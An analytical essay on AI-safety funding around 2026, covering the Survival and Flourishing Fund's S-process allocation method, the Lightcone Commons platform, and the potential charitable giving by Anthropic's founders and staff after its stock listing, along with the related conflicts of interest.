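Including grants made outside the rounds, the fund's giving totals $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024, $35 million for 2025 and $64 million for 2026. The increase in 2026 came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who is providing $29 million of the main round. Tallinn is providing the other $34.1 million, almost exactly what the fund recommended in 2025.

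Tallinn was calm about volatility partly because he gave away much less than he could have. Bankman-Fried's fund tried to grow as fast as his paper wealth, which is reasonable if the wealth is real and the danger is close. A donor who gives $35 million a year from a large fortune can keep giving through a crash, but may leave useful projects unfunded in good years.

Tallinn's wealth now depends on the kind of company he fears. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he called for a moratorium on training further AI models. A moratorium would probably cut the value of his Anthropic shares, so the call is good evidence that he is sincere. His sincerity doesn't settle whether he reduced the danger, because his early investment also helped Anthropic get started.

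### How evaluators combine their judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money using a method called the S-process. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, given how much the organisation has already received. These estimates usually fall as it receives more. The evaluators then take turns, each giving a little money to whichever option they now value most.

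Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each and give it in steps of $100,000. They score three applicants like this:

| | Ana: first $100,000 | Ana: second | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Law group | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Training course | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Ana goes first and funds the laboratory. Ben funds the course. Ana then funds the law group, which she values at 7, because she values more money for the laboratory at 6. Ben would have liked to give the laboratory its first $100,000, but Ana has already done that. He values the next $100,000 at only 2, so he gives the course a second grant, which he values at 5. If they had worked separately, Ben would also have funded the laboratory, and it would have received money that he thought almost useless.

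Ben could cheat by pretending not to like the laboratory and letting Ana pay for it, a small version of the free riding that is a problem across the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), who has evaluated for the fund four times, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system but says they can't do it without being obvious.

In a real round, the funders decide near the end how much money to give to each evaluator's choices. They can back several evaluators who disagree, so a project needs one strong supporter rather than a majority. This has made Tallinn's giving unusually broad. AI received about $29 million of the $34.3 million the fund allocated in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), but fertility, longevity and mathematics also received money. Earlier grants supported a campaign to give rivers legal rights. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds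 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each.

### The disputes of 2026

The fund received about 200 proposals for its 2026 main round, up from about 120 the year before. It told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes per proposal. One evaluator, who did not read any application in full, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the job took much longer, that the software was full of bugs, and that applicants had to wait five months from the deadline for a decision.

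The method also depends on evaluators drawing curves that accurately reflect their values. Another evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. That evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected, but a less obvious mistake would probably have gone uncorrected and affected how the money was distributed.

Staff replied that evaluators only had to form opinions on 50 proposals, which allowed 36 minutes per proposal, and that the fund has a faster route for urgent cases. About 40 people called speculators each hold a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, much like the Future Fund's regrantors. They approved more than $8 million in April and May. Even the critic thought the fund's choices probably achieved over half of what a better system could do with the same budget. One commenter could not recall any other grantmaker publicly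 criticising their own foundation like this.

The more serious dispute was over who could block a grant. SFC asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 potentially harmful proposals, and at first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication and says the panel only advises. SFC itself then declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended.

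A funder has good reason to refuse grants that could backfire. But SFC picked the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and preferred those active in the same area as the proposals, so some of them may compete with the applicants for money or influence. Only SFC's staff and the funders can see how each organisation answered, and five of the nine have not agreed to be named, so an applicant can't tell whether a rival helped to get the proposal rejected.

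The fund could withdraw recommendations even after publishing them. It announced its choices on 30 September and three days later withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, launched a rival to the fund's process that uses much of the same method. Any number of donors can join a round, follow the evaluators they trust, and share the cost of projects that several of them want (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

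Evaluators can ignore fields they don't know, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. Habryka can still refuse to process a grant through his own organisation, in which case the donor would have to pay it directly. The platform normally charges 5% on top of each grant, with 2% for the evaluators. This share gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as possible, whether or not the last grants on their lists are good.

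Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, hopes the platform will suit newly rich people who are too busy to start a foundation. He expects that, by default, such donors will pick safe, obvious charities or put off giving for years. Habryka thinks someone who doesn't already trust an evaluator needs about 10 hours to choose one, or about 50 to choose projects without help. That is still much less work than hiring staff.

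Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors gave another $10 million. A conditional pledge like this might have helped B612. Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million in total, but by November the platform expected about $45 million. It had promised recommendations by late October but had published no list of grants by 1 November, though Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced that it was getting $275,000.

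Donors on the platform must pay within two months of confirming their grants, or Habryka will bar them from every later round and try to replace them. The threat may get a donor who is slow or has second thoughts to pay. It would not have protected anyone from Bankman-Fried, who had no legitimate money to pay with, and it can't stop a bankruptcy court from reclaiming a grant that the charity has already spent.

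## Anthropic's founders and employees after the 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic's shareholders could soon have far more to give than Moskovitz, Buterin and Tallinn combined. On 18 November 2026 the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and, as Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), raised a record $81.3 billion.

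The founders, the staff and the company have promised many of their shares to charity or other public purposes:

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | When most of it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Between May and November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | 0.24 billion | $20 billion | Spring 2027 |
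| Company's match of those pledges | 0.56 billion | $46 billion | Spring 2027 |

The last two rows are the least certain. They restate at $83 an estimate that TechCrunch made at $95 a share.

The pledges total about $248 billion, or about 17% of Anthropic. That is 134 times what AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the share at roughly 20%, so staff may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimates.

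### From a pledge to a payment

Each founder has about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth $20 billion at the offer price. Eighty percent of that is $16 billion, but a founder has to take several steps before any of it reaches a safety researcher.

The donations still depend on each founder's willingness to give the money away. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. A founder could legally keep everything, and the record of the Giving Pledge is a reason for caution about expecting founders to fulfill their pledges.

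A lockup prevents the founders from selling shares for up to 365 days after the listing, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

The founder then has to choose where the shares go. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) mentions charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds. At the legal minimum of about 5%, a foundation with $16 billion would pay out about $800 million a year, while a donor-advised fund could pay out nothing for years.

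Finally, the four promises cover about three billion shares, three times as many as investors bought in the largest listing in history. Charities could not sell that many quickly without pushing the price down, so the money would take years to arrive even if every donor wanted to give immediately.

The value of the founders' pledge keeps changing with Anthropic's share price. In October, at the last private price, the pledge was worth about $79 billion. It was worth $112 billion at the offer price and $131 billion at the end of the first day's trading, when the shares closed at $97.17. Two trading days later they closed at $87.64, and the pledge was worth $118 billion. The founders had not changed their pledge, but its value had fallen by $13 billion, which is seven times the AI-safety field's expected giving for the year.

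### The staff and the match

Employees will probably give sooner. Most face a lockup of up to 180 days, and many can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also gives them an unusual incentive by adding three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch's estimates imply that about two-thirds of the pledged stock gets the three-to-one match.

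If an early employee donates $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing, the company's match raises the total going to charity to $4 million. Selling the shares and paying tax at 24% would have left the employee with $760,000, so each dollar the employee gives up moves more than $5 to charity. The company pays the match in its own shares, so other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic recorded $541 million in expenses for the programme in 2025, the year before the listing.

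Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part. TechCrunch estimates that the average participant has pledged between $7 million and $8 million, and that the match raises this to about $25 million. Early employees must account for much of the total, so most participants will have less than the average. Still, many will have too much money to give away casually but not enough to justify hiring staff.

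Such donors often use donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with several providers. Adam Nash, who runs one of them, Daffy, says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that he expects this younger generation to give more quickly, though he has a business interest in saying so. Accounts at four of the largest providers pay out an average of nearly 15% a year. At that rate, charities would receive about $10 billion a year from $66 billion in staff pledges and matching shares.

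### A fund that the company still owns

The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but the fund is a company that Anthropic owns. According to the filing, the shares don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the fund holds them. Wealth will leave Anthropic when the fund gives shares away or spends the money from selling them. Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until the board approves a separate way of governing it.

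Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company, which it says gives it the flexibility to mix different kinds of giving (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). A private foundation would have had to pay out a minimum each year and file public tax returns. In eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, points out that Anthropic keeps control of the decisions and can choose how much to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

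The fund could grow much faster than the share price. Each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from $83, the board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund. The price must close above the new milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The first milestone is $124.50. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and another 2% would add about $45 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund. The highest price on the first day of trading was $114.99 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

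### Giving away shares without giving up votes

Founders of other companies often delay giving because they would lose votes along with their shares. Anthropic's founders have removed that obstacle. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A company that the seven founders own together holds this share, which pays no dividends and has no claim on Anthropic's value.

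A founder keeps a say in how to vote that share by retaining at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they had at the listing. For a founder who had 240 million shares, the minimum is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. The founders own about 9% of Anthropic. If they all kept their pledges, they would own about 2% and still have a majority of these votes.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits their control by electing a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely.

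Fear of losing control is not a plausible reason for a founder to delay giving. Under the arrangement, someone could give away nearly everything and still help run the company whose share price determines the value of the charities' shares. The charities would have little say, because the fund's shares and the matching shares have no votes while Anthropic or its subsidiary owns them.

### How much could reach AI safety

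None of the four promises reserves any money for AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' pledge in a January essay as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic says the $70 billion fund could, for example, help workers who lose out to AI, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It says safety research mostly belongs inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund may therefore do little for independent safety researchers. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying, which presumably includes lobbying for AI safety laws.

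The company's recent commitments outside the fund also go mostly to causes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is 9% of the $440 million total.

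The founders and staff may choose differently from the company. Many have close ties to effective altruism. As doctoral students, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charities do the most good. People who joined because they thought AI was dangerous are more likely than most to fund work on AI safety. But effective altruists also favour global health and animal welfare, which are competing for the same shares. The philosopher Peter Singer, who has influenced many technology donors, called the moment a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

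If the founders gave 10% of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year. Added to the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, that would raise the total by about 60%. Here is the same calculation with other shares, and with an 80% fall in the share price:

| Share of the founders' pledge given to AI safety | Per year at $83 a share | Per year after an 80% fall |
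|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $67 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $1.12 billion | $224 million |
| 30% | $3.36 billion | $672 million |

AI safety and nuclear security together received at most about 0.6% of ultra-wealthy Americans' giving in 2025. Anthropic's founders will probably give these fields a larger proportion of their donations, but nobody outside the group knows how much larger. Funding for these fields depends more on which causes the donors choose than on the share price, even if the shares fall severely.

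### The estimate of $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast for the whole industry. In a May 2026 blog post, she estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. This would be 6% of what Americans gave to all causes in 2025, and 20 times what AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026.

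Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year assumes that the companies' valuations hold and that people give what they say they intend to. The donations promised at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's shares were together worth perhaps $470 billion at recent prices, so $37 billion would be about 8% of the total each year. She was writing before Anthropic's listing, so this is only a check on whether her figure is plausible today. Giving at that rate is possible, since the foundations of the Giving Pledge's living original signers paid out a median of 9.2% in 2023. But the OpenAI Foundation's goal of $1 billion for its first year is less than half a percent of its stake, and Anthropic's founders may not be free to sell most of their shares until November 2027.

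The estimate of $37 billion a year is a reasonable guess at what the AI fortunes could support in the 2030s if they last, but it is much too high for 2027. If a tenth of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, twice its expected total for 2026.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks the peril and promise of AI should give these donors more urgency than earlier ones had. But he also says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

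### What recipients are doing to prepare

Charities are spending money now to prepare for donations that may not come. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, can reach only people with mobile phones. It offers phones for about $15 each, usually deducting the cost from the first payment, and this year it raised money to build a supply chain for many more phones. Once it has them, it can give out much more money without starting a new kind of program.

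AI-safety organisations have a harder job because they need people who take years to train. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months, plans to reach about 50 within a year, and is building a San Francisco campus for more than 200 people. Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice to major donors, and Lightcone Commons aims to hold a funding round every month.

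Even these plans may be too small. Coefficient Giving's AI teams are committing about $23 million per person this year. At that rate, the extra $1.12 billion a year in the example would require 49 more grantmakers, which would more than double the current 43. If the money arrived before there were enough grantmakers, donors who didn't want to wait would have good reason to send it to GiveDirectly.

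Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds wild animal welfare research, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Shorb expects medium-sized donors to matter a great deal. Several hundred Anthropic employees would be safer for a charity than a single donor like Bankman-Fried, because they would not all change their minds at once, though a fall in Anthropic's shares would still reduce the wealth of all of them.

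### Donors who depend on the company

The most obvious objection to this money is that its owners may favour work that suits Anthropic. Suppose a campaign for strict AI laws would lower the company's value by 10%. A founder who had pledged to donate 80% of a $20 billion stake would lose $400 million from the share they kept, and the causes they planned to support would lose $1.6 billion. The pledge makes the conflict of interest less selfish but doesn't remove it, because even a donor who wanted nothing for themselves would have a reason to protect the share price.

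Such a donor could favor some kinds of safety work over others without being dishonest. Research that makes AI models more reliable is easy to support because it can both reduce the danger and improve the product, while a campaign to stop training larger models could only hurt the product. If donors reject a little more of the work that could hurt the product each year, the field's priorities could shift toward what AI companies find convenient without anyone intending it.

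Jaan Tallinn owns Anthropic shares but still wants a moratorium on AI training. He is also putting at least $5 million into a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security before releasing models.

People who receive the money, or hope to, may also avoid criticising the company. Wolfolds says nonprofits tend to redirect their programmes "toward where the money is". The number of donors offers some protection, because a group that offends one employee can ask another. Donors can also give anonymously through a donor-advised fund, so that groups don't know whom to flatter. But a research group that publishes a damning report on Anthropic's models might reasonably expect most of the staff to be unreceptive to it.

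Some people suspect that the giving is meant to improve Anthropic's reputation. The company announced the fund eight days before making its filing public, as public reactions to AI grew more negative, Rao notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026). In the announcement, the company contrasts the fund with the growing share awards other technology companies give their executives. The fellowship for nonprofits also has commercial value, since host organisations get free credits for Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Fortune, 2026).

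Anthropic says its founders made their pledge when they started the company, long before it was worth much or had many critics. Concern for the company's image therefore explains the timing of the fund better than it explains the pledge. A donor's wish for good publicity also doesn't make a food parcel less useful to a hungry family. The motive matters more for AI safety, because someone who wants to be liked will prefer food banks to research on how AI systems deceive people. The first $500,000 of Anthropic's San Francisco money went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, the local charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme.

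### Keeping some money independent

Like Good Ventures, these donors could remove much of the conflict by selling their shares once the lockup ends. They could also let people with no stake in Anthropic choose the grants. Coefficient Giving's policy of donating its new AI investments to a malaria charity follows similar reasoning. A founder who still worked at Anthropic would keep a personal interest in its success, but the money already set aside for charity would no longer depend on the company's success.

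The Astralis Foundation has a stricter safeguard. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. By August it had raised more than $60 million in 2026, and it hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It is considering work on the oversight of AI companies, where independence matters most.

Astralis shows that a funder can turn this money down and still grow, but it is small. Its $100 million would be about 5% of the field's expected giving for 2026, or 3% if Anthropic's founders added $1.12 billion a year. Independent donors would then have to give much more to maintain their share. They could also concentrate on work that other donors will find awkward to support, such as testing Anthropic's models or campaigning for rules the company opposes.

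### The White House and effective altruism

Donors with ties to effective altruism also face attacks from the Trump White House. Olson reports that the administration's criticism has emphasised the movement's interest in animals and its attempts to compare the value of different lives, including those of people not yet born. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, drew attention to a 2010 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell in which Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich called this and similar views "insane beliefs".

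The sentence sounds callous out of context, but someone with a fixed sum to spend may have to choose between a programme that mostly saves babies and one that mostly saves adults. They face that choice even if they refuse to compare the two, so people who strongly disagree with Amodei's ratio may still need one of their own.

Criticism of effective altruism could push donors toward causes that are less likely to be attacked in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one of Anthropic's founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the government-backed investment accounts for children. Elon Musk, who said Anthropic should give its shares "directly to the public", has promised one SpaceX share to every American child. Donald Trump praised him for the gift, which is worth about $10.5 billion. There is no evidence that this criticism prompted the founder's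 donation, but executives have a reason to want the president's approval because the government can regulate their companies.

AI safety could suffer even if donors ignore the attacks. A research group that wants to advise Republicans may hesitate to take money from people the White House has ridiculed, just as some groups worry about Moskovitz's support for Democrats. Donors may also give more quietly, which would protect them but make it harder to know who funds what.

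So far the attacks don't seem to have reduced total giving. Funders expect to give far more to AI safety in 2026 than they did in 2025, and Pollard reports that effective altruist ideas are recovering in the technology circles where the new money is. The effect of the attacks will be clearer after spring 2027, when the employees can start giving away most of their shares.
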